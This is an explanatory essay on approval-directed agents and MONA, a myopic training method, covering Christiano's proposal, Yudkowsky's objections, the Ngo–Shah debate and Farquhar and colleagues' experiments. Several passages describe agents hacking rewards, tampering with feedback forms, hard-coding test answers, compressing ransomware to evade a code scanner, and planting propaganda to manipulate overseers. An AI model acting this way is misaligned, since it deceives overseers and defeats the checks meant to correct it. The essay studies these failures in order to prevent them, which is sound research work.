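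Christiano also considers how long reflection might make the scheme fail. After thinking for a very long time, Hugh might care less about the real world or become convinced that he is living in a simulation. Christiano would therefore ask what Hugh would say after a few hours at his desk under normal conditions, because that is less likely to change his values.

A designer could also specify the wrong overseer by mistake. If Arthur were predicting the approval of another intelligent being, that being would have reason to approve only of actions that looked reasonable to the real Hugh, because otherwise Hugh would notice the error and fix it. Christiano thinks a failed description of Hugh is unlikely to match another intelligence of similar ability. He takes the risk more seriously when Arthur learns from examples, because someone else might gain access to the system and enter false ratings.

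Arthur might fail to predict what Hugh approves of. Christiano doubts that this is a serious problem, because even a weak reasoner can learn that Hugh disapproves of actions that take control away from him. Christiano expects ordinary misunderstandings to leave Arthur inactive, and Hugh can give Arthur a high rating for asking him questions when unsure.

### Act-based agents and Yudkowsky's objection

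In 2014, Christiano doubted that developers could produce an approval-directed agent by searching through many possible agents and choosing one by its behaviour, because an agent that earned approval in every test might not seek it outside the tests. He later withdrew this conclusion and said that powerful search, or the gradual adjustment used to train neural networks, could probably produce approval-directed agents.

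He also described a training procedure in which the agent carries out most of its actions without review, but describes a small share to a human operator instead of carrying them out. The operator scores each one from −1 to 1, with help from other agents that look for faults. Because the agent doesn't carry out the actions under review, it can't improve their scores by tampering with the results. It can still write a persuasive description, and *Abstract approval-direction* warns that merely viewing an optimized action could distort the operator's judgement. MONA, which David Lindner discusses in an interview with Filan (2025), later relied on the same kind of judgement.

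Christiano came to treat approval-directed agents as one kind of "act-based" agent. The term also covers agents that do what the user would tell them to do and agents that do what the user would prefer. All of them follow the short-term preferences the user would have after reflection. A reader's comment, *act-based = based on short-term preferences-on-reflection*, illustrates this with the game-playing program AlphaZero. Its long-term preference is to win, its short-term preference is the move its network immediately suggests, and its short-term preference on reflection is the move it chooses after an extensive search.

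Christiano argues that these agents can tolerate a poor model of what people want. Even a very rough model should predict that users don't approve of being killed. An agent that gets many details wrong may still ask for instructions and avoid manipulating anyone.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who is much more pessimistic about such designs, objected that a learned predictor might generalize badly. It might infer from many examples that people approve of whatever maximizes some measure of value, get that measure slightly wrong, and predict that people would approve of an action that kills them. Christiano replied that this would be a comically bad prediction, since people so obviously wouldn't approve of being killed. He expected errors about people to produce regrettable mistakes rather than the intelligent pursuit of an alien goal.

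Yudkowsky answered that a prediction can be obviously wrong to a human and still be reasonable given the data. He imagined ten barrels that a person can look into but an AI cannot. The first nine contain red balls, so the AI predicts red for the tenth, which contains white ones. The person can see at once that the prediction is wrong, but the AI could not have learned that from the first nine barrels.

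He also thought that an agent could predict approval correctly and still do something fatal, by finding an extreme proposal that the overseer would mistakenly approve. This objection is harder to answer, because better prediction doesn't remove the overseer's error. Comparing many actions also makes rare errors matter more. If Hugh would badly overrate one action in a million and Arthur compares a million actions, Arthur will probably find one that Hugh overrates, and may choose it for that reason. Christiano's answer depends on assistants that expose the flaw or on internal approval that prevents the search.

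*"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* discusses approval-directed agents separately from Iterated Distillation and Amplification (IDA), the family of training methods that Christiano hoped would produce them. It says such an agent wouldn't lie to its supervisors, since they wouldn't want it to, but warns that this "sounds much simpler than it is".

Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how much early experiments could settle. Christiano thought that how hard it is to learn what people would reject was an empirical question. Yudkowsky worried that a simple system might appear to learn the concept perfectly only because its tests resembled its training examples, and that the important case would come later, when a mistake could no longer be corrected.

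## Training with one-step credit and far-sighted approval

Christiano's agent predicts its overseer's rating and acts on the prediction. Farquhar and colleagues instead use approval as a reward during training, which let them test the idea on language models. In their method, MONA, any foresight that the training rewards must come from the overseer.

### The procedure

Training starts with a full episode, in which the agent acts and the environment responds until the task ends. Each action then gets two scores. One is the immediate reward for what that step achieved, such as passing a test. The other is the approval score, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improved the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate from the situation and the action, without seeing how the rest of the task went. The algorithm makes each action more or less likely based on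 that action's two scores, without using scores from later steps.

To compare this with ordinary RL, let r(i) be the immediate reward for the action at step i, and A(i) the approval score for that action. T is the last step, γ is the discount rate, and E[…] means the average over chance events and the agent's own later choices. Each kind of training pushes the agent towards the action with the largest value of one of these expressions:

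- Ordinary RL: r(i) + E[γ·r(i+1) + γ²·r(i+2) + … + γ^(T−i)·r(T)]
- One-step reward alone: r(i)
- MONA: r(i) + A(i)

The second expression is the first with γ set to 0. It trains an agent to maximize immediate reward, which is enough for only a few tasks. Adding the overseer's approval, A(i), makes training account for later consequences, but only those the overseer can foresee. Reward and approval can be hard to separate in practice, and Farquhar and colleagues used a single score for both in their language-model experiments.

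Training a chatbot on people's ratings of single replies is already close to MONA. MONA extends this to agents that take many steps, and can include the environment's immediate reward along with the approval.

In the adviser example, step one has no immediate reward, so one-step reward alone gives the agent no reason to prefer any action there. Ordinary RL passes the recorded score back to step one and reinforces altering the form. MONA instead uses the overseer's forecast as the approval score for step one. The forecast is 0.6 for honest advice, 0.8 for flattery and 0.3 for altering the form, so MONA reinforces flattery. MONA uses the recorded score only as the immediate reward for sending the form in step two. The agent can learn from that score how best to send a form, but not that altering the form beforehand raises the score.

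### Staying within what the overseer understands

Farquhar and colleagues compare the strategies that human experts can understand to the area lit by a spotlight. Ordinary RL does not restrict an agent to those strategies. When AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, one of its moves baffled top players, who at first took it for a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. In Go, a baffling move that wins is a good move, because the rules define winning exactly. When the reward is only a rough measure of what people want, a baffling strategy that scores well might be brilliant or exploiting the measure, and the overseer may be unable to tell which.

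Much research on oversight tries to help people judge more kinds of behaviour. MONA instead tries to avoid rewarding the agent for behaviour that people can't judge. The overseer doesn't have to recognise a bad strategy, as long as they don't give its first step an especially high score. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* illustrates this with an agent that writes tests for its own code. The overseer would give easily exploited tests a mediocre score because they don't look very useful, even if the overseer never thought of the exploit.

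Farquhar and colleagues give a more alarming example. Suppose an agent in training to make money discovers that it can email ransomware. Its developers did not anticipate this, but they have a scanner that checks outgoing code and catches the agent. If they train against the scanner with ordinary RL, the agent may learn to compress the malicious code so that the scanner misses it, because compression leads to more money later. Under MONA, the reward for compressing the code depends only on how useful the overseer thinks compression is. If compressed code looks no more useful than uncompressed code, training gives the agent no incentive to compress it.

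This protection is limited because MONA removes the reward for disguise without adding a penalty. An overseer who sees compression as harmless will score it about the same as the alternative, so the training doesn't push the agent away from it.

An agent limited to actions its overseer can judge in advance can still do things the overseer could not. For example, a programmer can often see that a test covers an important case without having thought of that test. An agent could also propose an unfamiliar plan and explain why it would work. But it loses brilliant moves that nobody can justify in advance.

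The approach assumes that single actions are easier to evaluate than long sequences and, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, that single-step hacks are usually less dangerous than multi-step ones. One reason for the second assumption is that designers can choose steps small enough to limit the damage. Another is that rewards for distant outcomes encourage an agent to gain resources or influence that would help with almost any goal, while a single-step hack is more likely to produce something useless. Both assumptions become doubtful when steps are large. For example, an agent that can run a long script or email every customer in one step can do a lot of harm.

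### Incentives as paths in a diagram

Farquhar and colleagues also state the incentive argument as a theorem. Their method comes from *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) and uses causal influence diagrams. A diagram has a node for each variable and an arrow wherever one variable directly affects another, and the arrows never form a loop. Decision nodes stand for the agent's choices, and utility nodes stand for the quantities it is supposed to maximize. The remaining nodes stand for other variables, such as the state of the world.

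One of their examples is a system that recommends posts to a user and earns reward for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, and the opinions affect the clicks:

posts → opinions → clicks

The system could therefore gain by changing the user's opinions, for instance by showing emotional posts that make the user's clicks easier to predict. Everitt and colleagues suggest instead rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. The posts may still change the user's opinions, but those changes no longer affect the reward. Farquhar and colleagues regard this design as a special case of MONA with no reward from the environment.

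Everitt and colleagues define an "instrumental control incentive" by supposing that an agent follows a best policy, but one variable, X, takes the value it would have had under a different decision, while the decision's other effects stay the same. The agent has an incentive to control X if this would change the expected utility under every best policy.

They prove that a diagram allows this incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through X to a utility node. The path is necessary because the agent can't affect X if no path leads there from the decision, and gains nothing by changing X if no path leads from X to a utility node.

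Theorem 3.1 in the MONA paper applies this test to a single action. Under ordinary RL, the agent has a control incentive on the state that the action directly produces and on every later state and reward. Under MONA, the agent still has a control incentive on that state, and on the immediate reward and approval score for that step, but not on any later state or reward.

In the proof for ordinary RL, the action affects the next state, which affects the state after that, and so on to the end of the episode. Each state also affects the reward at its own step. Ordinary RL counts all these rewards as utility, so every later state lies on a path from the action to a utility node.

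MONA changes only the utility nodes. The action still affects every later state, and those states still affect their own rewards, but the only utility nodes for this action are its immediate reward and its approval score. No arrow leads from a later state or reward to either of them, so no path to a utility node passes through the later nodes, and the incentive is absent.

In the adviser example, altering the form produces full marks under both kinds of training. Under MONA, though, those marks are not part of the utility for the step-one action. If the overseer read the completed form before scoring step one, the marks would again affect that utility, through the approval score.

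The theorem shows that no choice of numbers can create an incentive unless the diagram contains a path. A path makes an incentive possible, but the diagram can't show how strong it would be.

### What the theorem leaves open

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem leaves an incentive to influence the present approval score, since an agent can still gain by making its action look better than it is. Christiano hoped for an agent that would gain nothing by inflating all of its overseer's ratings, because it would compare actions under the same set of ratings. A MONA agent is trained on the scores it receives, so it can gain from such inflation if its action takes effect before the overseer scores it. Keeping outcomes from the overseer doesn't prevent this when the action is itself a persuasive message that the overseer has to read.

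A hack can also earn a high reward within one step. Some of the coding agents that Farquhar and colleagues trained hard-coded the test answers. A penalty for overlong code removed the incentive to do this, but that fix came from the reward rather than the short horizon. In the adviser example, suppose that editing the form immediately registers a score of 1.0. The objective for tampering is then 1.0 + 0.3 = 1.3, compared with 0.8 for flattery and 0.6 for honest advice, so MONA reinforces tampering too. Farquhar and colleagues therefore want each step to be too small, by a safe margin, for the agent to do unacceptable harm within it, and they admit that this may severely constrain a very capable system.

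An agent can also affect something without having an incentive to control it. Everitt and colleagues explicitly exclude such side effects from their definition. An adviser that flatters clients to win approval may make them overconfident or dependent, even though neither result brings it any reward.

Even a multi-step hack can survive, because an agent may set one up by accident. Suppose, to extend the example with an invented detail, that the adviser can offer clients a shorter form. The overseer scores this 0.9 because people dislike long forms. Nobody has noticed that the new form records a blank answer as full marks. At step two, the agent finds that encouraging clients to skip questions produces higher scores, and training reinforces this. The hack needs both steps, but training rewarded each one separately and passed no credit from the second to the first.

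Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that such accidents prevent a straightforward proof that myopic training rules out any class of hacks. They consider an accident much less dangerous than a deliberate search, because harmful strategies that look good over a long period are hard to find, and an agent seems very unlikely to come across one without planning. This argument is convincing for a hack that depends on a long series of precise preparations, but less so when overseers generally like something that also weakens the measurement, such as shorter forms, simpler tests or fewer requests for permission. The agent will then often take the first step, weakening the measurement, and only has to discover the second.

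The theorem also describes what training rewards, which may differ from the goals the trained system ends up with. A system could reason about its own future and choose an action that commits it to a long plan, even though training gave it no reason to.

### Credit for M further steps

Designers can also choose a credit horizon between one step and the whole episode. Farquhar and colleagues call this M-step myopia, and the agent should maximize:

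E[r(i) + γ·r(i+1) + … + γ^M·r(i+M) + A(i+M+1)]

An action gets credit for its immediate reward and the rewards of the next M steps, and the overseer's approval replaces all later rewards. When M covers the rest of the episode, this is ordinary RL. At M = 0 it differs slightly from MONA, because the formula adds the approval score for the next action instead of the current one.

A fixed M-step limit can give rewards within M steps their full value and give later rewards no direct credit. Under heavy discounting, by contrast, a large enough distant reward can outweigh the discount.

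In the two-step adviser example, M = 1 already covers the recorded score, so the agent learns to alter the form. If the agent didn't send the form until step five, tampering at step one would get no credit for the recorded score unless M was at least 4. The limit can therefore protect against a hack only if the reward arrives more than M steps later.

Even then, the protection is incomplete. Farquhar and colleagues warn that once credit extends past a single step, rewards beyond the limit can influence an action indirectly by changing how the agent behaves in the steps between. The invented example below shows how this can happen when M = 1, γ = 1 and approval is left out.

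At step one, the agent can alter the form or leave it alone. At step two, it can schedule another call for a reward of 1.1, or send the form and receive the recorded score, which is 1.0 if it altered the form and 0.7 if it didn't. With no other reward, it schedules the call because 1.1 is higher than either score, so altering the form gains it nothing.

Now add a reward of 0.5 at step three, which the agent gets only if it has sent the form. The step-two action gets credit for this reward, so sending the form is worth 1.5 with tampering or 1.2 without. Both beat the call, so the agent learns to send the form. Once it does, tampering at step one raises the step-two reward from 0.7 to 1.0, so it also learns to tamper. The step-one action never gets credit for the step-three reward, but that reward makes tampering worthwhile.

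Theorem 3.1 doesn't cover this effect because it applies to one action with the agent's later behaviour held fixed, whereas training changes behaviour at every step. Farquhar and colleagues think the outcome is hard to predict but probably less harmful than optimizing directly for the distant reward.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* defines the intermediate cases differently. Its objective is a discounted sum of approval scores over h steps:

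E[A(i) + γ·A(i+1) + … + γ^(h−1)·A(i+h−1)]

With h = 1, the agent gets credit only for the approval of its present action. With h = 2, it can also gain by acting now to make its next action look better to the overseer. The opportunities for manipulation therefore differ, so a result for one definition may not apply to the other.

A longer credit horizon usually makes an agent more capable and leaves more room for multi-step hacks, but not always. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns a total reward of 91, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. The one-step agent does better because the action it prefers happens to lead to better rewards later. Designers therefore can't assume that shortening the horizon always makes an agent safer or that lengthening it always makes the agent more capable.

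### Where developers place the method

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan, presents MONA as a complement to better oversight, meant to address bad behaviour that nobody detects during training. In a post, Google DeepMind (2025) describes the aim as keeping an AI system's long-term planning understandable to humans.

The plan compares MONA with other ways to limit how hard an agent optimizes. A "satisficer" takes the first action that is good enough, and a "quantilizer" picks at random from the best few per cent of actions. Google DeepMind doubts that either is worthwhile, because they make an agent's decisions worse everywhere, while MONA's short training horizon restricts only long-range optimization. Google DeepMind also says that most such methods have not been tested in frontier AI systems, and calls MONA a notable exception. That description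 is generous, since MONA's language-model tests used Gemini 1.5 Flash on tasks with only two steps.

MONA's developers introduced it as preparation for much more capable systems and did not recommend it for the systems of the time. Shah and Farquhar (2026) wrote in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that their team at Google DeepMind now focuses more on getting its work into production. They still call the 2025 plan the best place to read about the team's overall vision.

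*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, from March 2026, emphasises that MONA relies on the quality of its overseer. It argues that the method addresses one kind of failure but depends on a solution to another, and that the main engineering task is now to build approval models with enough foresight to train a useful agent without giving it an incentive to hack its reward again.

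## The case that myopic training gives up much and protects little

An approval model that predicts consequences well enough to train a useful agent might also predict them well enough to reward manipulation. Richard Ngo argued this in 2020, more than four years before the MONA paper, in an online post that started a long exchange with other AI safety researchers. He thought that scoring actions by their predicted consequences would make RL much harder, and he couldn't find a clear safety benefit.

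Ngo considers an agent trained with one-step credit and foresight approval, and writes M(s,a) for the approval score of action a in situation s. His argument is about agents that act in the world, and he grants that it applies less to systems that only propose high-level ideas, such as scientific theories.

### Judging an email before the reply

Suppose an agent sends an email. An overseer using foresight approval has to decide immediately whether the email was good. In ordinary RL, Ngo says, the overseer can give the email a reward of 0 and wait for the response. If the response is good, the overseer rewards the agent then, and the algorithm assigns some of the credit to the email. Similarly, a speech is easier to judge after hearing the audience's reaction, and a startup idea is easier to judge after somebody has tried it.

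Ngo concludes that an overseer who scores actions before seeing their outcomes must predict every mechanism the agent is supposed to learn, and so must be more intelligent than the agent, perhaps by a wide margin. A simple program can tell whether AlphaGo has won a game. Ngo thinks AlphaGo would have taken years or decades longer to develop if its developers had needed to understand the advantages of each move before rewarding it.

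He doesn't think waiting for results is much of a drawback. He expects most training to happen in simulation, where playing an episode forward is easy, and many real mistakes show up within minutes, as when an agent takes a wrong turn and goes back. Once developers deploy an agent, they can also reward it for what its actions led to a week or a month later.

Later evidence can even help an overseer judge an agent's thoughts. If an agent changes its plan sharply when the overseer starts paying closer attention, the original plan was probably manipulative. The overseer can discourage such plans by penalizing them, but only if it hasn't already given a final score.

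Rohin Shah, who later became the senior author of the MONA paper, replied that somebody has to forecast long-run effects under any scheme, because nobody can wait 100 years to score one action. If the overseer doesn't make the forecast, the agent has to, and Shah saw no good way to ensure that the agent would choose what people consider good. Ngo had already conceded that training agents to make plans lasting years or decades would require forecasts, so they disagreed mainly about consequences that appear within minutes or months.

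Over that range, Ngo is right that training on approval discards useful information. The people who bought televisions on a chatbot's advice changed their ratings once they learned what they had bought. But an agent can also influence how people respond to its actions. If it emails a customer promising a refund that the company will never pay, the customer may send a delighted reply, and ordinary RL would then reinforce the promise.

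Shah also suggested using hindsight approval. Ngo agreed that this would recover some of the lost information but also create more room for manipulation.

Shah pointed to methods designed to make the overseer cleverer than the agent. In iterated amplification, a person breaks a hard judgement into parts and consults AI systems about them. In debate, two AI systems argue before a judge, so the judge and the first system together act as overseer of the second. These combined overseers are too slow to do the work, but they can train a fast agent. The agent could be cleverer than any unaided human but less clever than its overseer, and it could still use a strategy that the overseer hadn't thought of but would have found with enough time.

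Ngo considered amplification important, but saw no reason for an amplified overseer to give approval scores instead of rewards. A strong overseer who watches events unfold can notice that an earlier score was wrong and add a later reward to correct it. That would make evaluation more accurate, or let the overseer spend less effort on each judgement. The saved effort could matter, because Ngo expected evaluation to use by far the most resources of any part of amplification.

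Lindner thinks an overseer can manage with less ability than Ngo supposed. In his interview with Filan, he said he often recognises a student's research proposal as a great idea although he would never have come up with it himself. This is a fair objection to the claim that the overseer must be more intelligent. However, research proposals are close to the kind of high-level idea that Ngo exempted, and they are weaker evidence about an agent that has to take hundreds of actions whose value depends on details.

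Ngo said that he would view myopic training more favorably if credit assignment over long periods turned out to be a major obstacle for RL. Language-model agents have since made this problem more prominent, which strengthens the case for scoring every step.

### Turning an approval score into a reward

Ngo also argued that a short credit horizon does not by itself change which behaviour training favours. He showed how to construct, for any approval function, a reward function that makes the same actions best under ordinary RL.

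The construction uses the optimal Q-function. Q(s,a) is the return an agent gets if it takes action a in situation s and then acts as well as possible. If s′ is the next situation and a′ is an action available there, then

Q(s,a) = R(s,a,s′) + γ · max Q(s′,a′)

where the maximum is over all the actions a′. Suppose the designer already has an approval function M and wants a reward function R whose optimal Q-function is M. Replacing Q with M and rearranging gives

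R(s,a,s′) = M(s,a) − γ · max M(s′,a′)

The reward for an action is its approval score minus the discounted score of the best action available next. If the agent then takes that best action, it gets the subtracted amount back. In a three-step episode where the agent acts as well as possible after its first action, with M₁, M₂ and M₃ as the approval scores of the actions it takes, the return is

(M₁ − γM₂) + γ(M₂ − γM₃) + γ²M₃ = M₁

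Everything except the first action's approval cancels, so an agent that maximizes its return will choose the action with the highest approval.

The adviser example shows how this works with numbers. The step-one scores below are the overseer's forecasts from the original example. The step-two scores are additional invented figures, and γ is 0.9. The episode ends after step two, so the reward for that step is its approval score with nothing subtracted.

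| Action at step one | Approval at step one | Best approval at step two | Converted reward at step one | Total return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest advice | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 − 0.45 = 0.15 | 0.15 + 0.45 = 0.6 |
| Flattery | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 − 0.63 = 0.17 | 0.17 + 0.63 = 0.8 |
| Altering the form | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 − 0.36 = −0.06 | −0.06 + 0.36 = 0.3 |

Ordinary RL on the converted reward ranks the three actions exactly as MONA does. It keeps the overseer's low opinion of altering the form and also the mistake about flattery. Ngo infers that a myopically trained agent can benefit from long-term planning just as an ordinary one can, because planning helps it work out which actions will score well. (Whether training produces an agent that thinks this way is a separate matter.)

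Shah accepted the conversion, at least when there are few enough actions to check every one, but saw no reason to use it. The agent can already read each action's value from its approval score, and converting the scores to rewards makes it work those values out again. In the table, honest advice and flattery differ by 0.2 in approval but by only 0.02 in step-one reward, so the agent has to learn the step-two values before it can detect most of the difference. Shah added that a designer could fit a fixed approval signal with supervised learning, which trains a system on examples with known answers, whereas the targets in Q-learning shift as the agent's own estimates change.

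Ngo agreed that myopic training would do better if the conversion were the only change. But he cared about the next step, when an overseer who gives rewards can start correcting earlier scores.

Another participant in the discussion objected that the conversion proves too much. Suppose M gives every action a random score. The formula still produces a reward function under which choosing the highest-scoring action is optimal, yet nobody would conclude that such an agent is likely to seek power. The objection seems right. The conversion shows that a safe reward function exists wherever a safe approval function does, but the approval function might still be much easier for people to write down.

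The equivalence also fails when the agent can interfere with the scores, as Ngo pointed out, and this is the case MONA's developers most wanted to address. Suppose altering the form raises the recorded approval at step two to 1.0, while the designer's formula still subtracts 0.36 because it assumes a score of 0.4. The return from altering the form is then −0.06 + 0.9 = 0.84, which is more than flattery's 0.8. With one-step credit, altering the form still earns 0.3.

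Ngo answered that an agent is very unlikely to start tampering by chance, because even basic precautions make it hard to find and rewrite the code that runs the training. If an agent does tamper, it probably already wanted to, and the designer's real problem is how it came to want that. This is convincing for an agent that would have to break into the training code, but much less so for one whose ordinary work includes writing its own tests or designing the feedback form, because that agent can weaken the measurement without breaking into anything. Ngo called this part of his argument very speculative. He also set aside the manipulation of people, which he thought an agent could easily begin by accident and then learn to do more often.

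### A book written one paragraph at a time

On manipulation, Ngo answers that an agent can influence an overseer through a future the overseer only imagines. He describes an agent that learns to write bestselling novels. To keep it from manipulating anyone, its designers let it write only one paragraph at a time and reward each paragraph separately.

The agent plans a novel that is good but also contains a lot of pro-AI propaganda. To judge how promising the first paragraph is, the overseer reads it and predicts the rest of the novel. The predicted text includes the propaganda, which slightly persuades the overseer. The overseer then scores the first paragraph slightly higher than it deserves, and training reinforces the agent's habit of planning to manipulate the overseer.

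Ngo argues that the overseer can't score the opening properly just by predicting that propaganda is coming. The propaganda may be part of what would make the book sell, so the overseer has to analyse it closely enough to predict its effect on readers. Ngo adds that if the overseer could always tell which passages were manipulative, there would be no need for myopic training.

Ngo accepts that nobody may be able to predict a novel in that much detail, but says that the overseer then can't reward any plan that depends on such detail. His example is an agent building a rocket in a simulation. To reward it for making a particular bolt, the overseer has to foresee, months ahead, that the rocket will need that bolt. Ngo thinks engineering generally depends on exact details more than persuasion does, so an overseer who could supervise the rocket's construction could probably also reconstruct the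 propaganda.

This is a problem for proposals to make approval models much more far-sighted. But a forecast can be detailed about some things without being detailed about everything. An engineer who approves a bolt needs to know the load it will carry, and can work that out without imagining what the agent might later write to persuade people. Ngo's argument is strongest when the persuasive material is the product, as in a novel, a speech or an advertising campaign.

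It also depends on whose future actions the overseer predicts. Farquhar and colleagues describe a cautious form of approval in which overseers ask how they would finish the task themselves. An overseer who imagines writing the rest of the novel won't imagine pages of pro-AI propaganda, so the propaganda can't raise their approval of the opening. Farquhar and colleagues think this is usually too restrictive, because the overseer can approve only of plans they could carry out alone. They prefer an overseer who assumes that the agent will continue the task, but who doesn't see what it does. Their experiments used this kind of approval, which is more vulnerable to the problem Ngo describes.

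Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, pointed out an exception. In imitative amplification, an overseer with AI assistance writes their own answer, and training pushes the agent's answer towards it. The score depends only on how closely the agent's paragraph matches the one the overseer would have written, so planning propaganda for later chapters doesn't raise the score. Hubinger warned that this protection disappears if the overseer reads and judges the agent's answers instead of measuring their distance from a model answer.

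Ngo called this a reasonable point and added a note about it to his post. The point didn't change his conclusion, because he doubted that an agent trained by imitation could compete with agents trained in other ways. Lindner also treats imitation as the safe end of a range, and hopes that training on approval can do better.

### Would training find the manipulative plan?

Filan put the book example to Lindner in 2025, but varied it so that the propaganda doesn't persuade the overseer. The overseer wants a book that sells, foresees that this one will, and doesn't notice the propaganda in it.

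Lindner accepted that the plan to write propaganda might score best even with one-step credit, but replied that training is much less likely to reach it. Training changes an agent gradually, towards behaviour that scores a little better than its current behaviour, and Ngo's story begins with an agent that already makes long-term plans to manipulate people. If an agent has no such habit, an overseer who predicts its next paragraphs has little reason to expect propaganda in them, so an opening paragraph that prepares for it gets no extra credit.

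Filan then invented a case, which he admitted was unrealistic, where gradual training does find the bad plan. An AI system designs chemicals for a person to assess. By chance it comes up with one that is mildly toxic to the brain and makes people feel good. The person imagines taking the chemical, feeling woozy and giving it a thumbs-up. They take this future approval as a good sign and approve of the chemical now. A slightly more toxic version scores slightly higher, so training gradually moves the system toward more toxic chemicals.

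Lindner accepted the logic but disputed how likely such a case was. He described the case as the outcome reward leaking into the approval score, because the person was approving of a forecast of their own approval.

Approval fails when the overseer can tell that an action will lead to a high reward but not that the agent will get it in a bad way. An overseer who doesn't foresee the reward gives the action no special credit, and one who foresees both the reward and the bad way the agent will get it disapproves. Better forecasting can therefore make approval less safe before it makes it safer.

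Lindner thinks this middle case is uncommon, because it takes someone who is very good at predicting results and very bad at seeing how they come about. He agreed that a prediction market might be an example. Filan offered delegation as another. An AI system might set up a company, write a program or instruct another person to reach some target, and the overseer can correctly predict that the target will be met without knowing how. Filan said a rule against creating such "optimizers" wouldn't help much, since even talking to a friend can amount to creating one.

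Lindner saw this as another way of bringing the outcome reward forward into the approval score. He said that designers have to avoid it, but that he had no general method for doing so. The delegation example makes the middle case look fairly ordinary. Managers often approve hiring an outside agency because it usually meets its targets, while knowing little about its methods. An overseer who judges an agent that routinely hands work to other programs will often be in the same position.

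### Whether small errors add up

Shah's main defence of myopic training was that small mistakes in a reward function can be catastrophic, while small mistakes in approval need not be. Most simple rewards encourage an agent to gain resources and resist interference, but approval does so only if the overseer thinks it is the right thing to do.

Shah gave the example of an RL agent in a boat-racing game that learned to go round in circles for points. A person scoring each action would not have approved of the circling. Shah conceded that a person handing out the rewards would probably have stopped it too, but thought people were generally better at judging actions than at setting rewards.

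Ngo answered with the example of an agent that picks berries. Rewarding it for berries gives it a reason to seek power, since power would help it get more. If the overseer instead approves of any action it expects to lead to more berries, and it forecasts correctly, it will also approve of steps towards power. An approval function without this effect may be harmless only because it doesn't guide the agent towards getting many berries. Shah replied that the overseer would see the agent trying to take over the world to get berries, and would disapprove.

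Alex Turner, who studies why AI systems might seek power, argued that using approval makes it harder to reward a takeover by accident. He compared rewarding an agent for "Turner has a fun day" with approving actions that he thinks will lead to a fun adventure. An agent that maximizes an imperfect version of the reward might take over the world without giving Turner a fun day. Approval would produce the same result only if many separate judgements all favoured the steps towards it.

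The strength of this argument depends on how independent the overseer's judgements are. Suppose, with invented figures, that a takeover needs ten steps and the overseer has a one in ten chance of wrongly favouring each. If the errors are independent, the chance that the overseer wrongly favours all ten is one in ten billion. If they all come from one false belief, such as that the agent is building a harmless berry business, the chance is about one in ten. Ngo essentially replied that the judgements aren't independent, because the overseer judges every action by whether it seems to lead to the same good result.

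Ngo seems right about a single overseer who follows a project from start to finish and understands it the same way throughout. Turner's point is stronger if different overseers judge different steps without relying on a shared account of what the agent is doing.

Turner also objected that Ngo was conflating manipulation with power-seeking. An agent might learn to influence its overseer's scores without trying to control anything else, and Turner expected approval to risk short-term manipulation more than long-term power-seeking. Ngo replied that a useful agent needs resources, and that a competent overseer will approve of acquiring them. If the overseer would approve only of authorised ways to gain power, a reward function could penalise unauthorised ways just as well, as long as the overseer could notice them in both cases.

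That condition limits Ngo's reply. Penalties and active disapproval both work only on behaviour that somebody notices. But when nobody notices what a step is for, ordinary RL still credits the step with the later reward, while foresight approval does not.

### Approving without a forecast

Near the end of their exchange, Shah summarised what he saw as his disagreement with Ngo, and Ngo broadly agreed. They differed over whether people can approve of an action without estimating how good its consequences will be. If people can't, an overseer trains a useful agent by imagining outcomes and judging how good they are, and Ngo sees little reason not to look at the real outcomes instead. If they can, approval may usefully guide an agent without rewarding everything that leads to an attractive result.

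Ngo thought that people routinely judge by outcomes. Shah said this didn't match his experience at all. He thought people mostly follow habits and rules of thumb, and predict consequences only when they face something new. He pointed out that most people reject killing one person to provide organs for five others, and he doubted that they reach that judgment by adding up the results.

Research on how people train machines offers some support for approval, but it doesn't settle the dispute. Farquhar and colleagues cite studies finding that human feedback often already takes future consequences into account, and that algorithms can use it with a short credit horizon. Shah had cited similar research in 2020. Ngo answered that it mostly concerned tasks where the trainer already knows what the agent should do, while he was interested in agents that find new strategies, whose value nobody knows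 beforehand.

He therefore asked for an example of supervising a complex task such as Go to a superhuman level without either valuing outcomes or gaining a great deal from seeing them. He suggested rewarding good reasoning steps without asking where they lead, but that seemed very hard to him. Shah's organ example doesn't meet this challenge, because it shows people ruling out an action rather than recognising a new one as good. In the adviser case, a rule against touching the feedback form would be enough to reject tampering, but the overseer would still have to predict how flattery affects the client in order to prefer honest advice.

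Shah conceded that an overseer training an agent more intelligent than itself would probably have to focus on consequences. But he expected overseers to be more intelligent than their agents, and so able to judge in other ways too. Ngo said he had already been assuming a more intelligent overseer, and that the answer would depend on how such an overseer reaches its judgements during amplification.

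## Does cutting the credit horizon stop multi-step manipulation?

Ngo and Shah argued mostly from imagined cases, such as agents that write novels or pick berries. Farquhar and colleagues later built three tasks in which an agent can weaken or evade a check at one step and benefit at a later one. They trained agents on each task with ordinary RL and with MONA and compared what the agents learned. Two of the tasks used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash as the agent and had two steps per episode. The third was a grid puzzle with episodes of up to 50 steps.

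In the main comparisons, agents trained with ordinary RL and agents trained with MONA received the same reward for the same behaviour at each step. They differed only in whether later rewards also counted towards earlier actions. So if only the ordinary RL agents learn a hack, the reason can't be that MONA had a better-informed overseer.

The experiments also test whether scoring every step is enough to prevent hacking. The language models trained with ordinary RL also received a score for each step, so if they still hack, step-by-step scoring is not enough.

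### Writing tests, then code

In the coding task, the agent writes ten tests for a short programming exercise, then writes code to pass them. The task represents cases where developers rely on an agent for part of its own evaluation.

A fixed copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash graded the tests. Each test earned 1 if its input was valid and its expected answer was correct, 0.3 if only one of these was true, and 0 if neither was. The scoring didn't measure coverage, so ten copies of one easy test could earn full marks. The code earned the share of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus 0.002 per character. The test-writing reward had a tenth of the weight of the coding reward.

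The scores in this table are invented, but they follow those rules and show how the two kinds of training can favour different tests.

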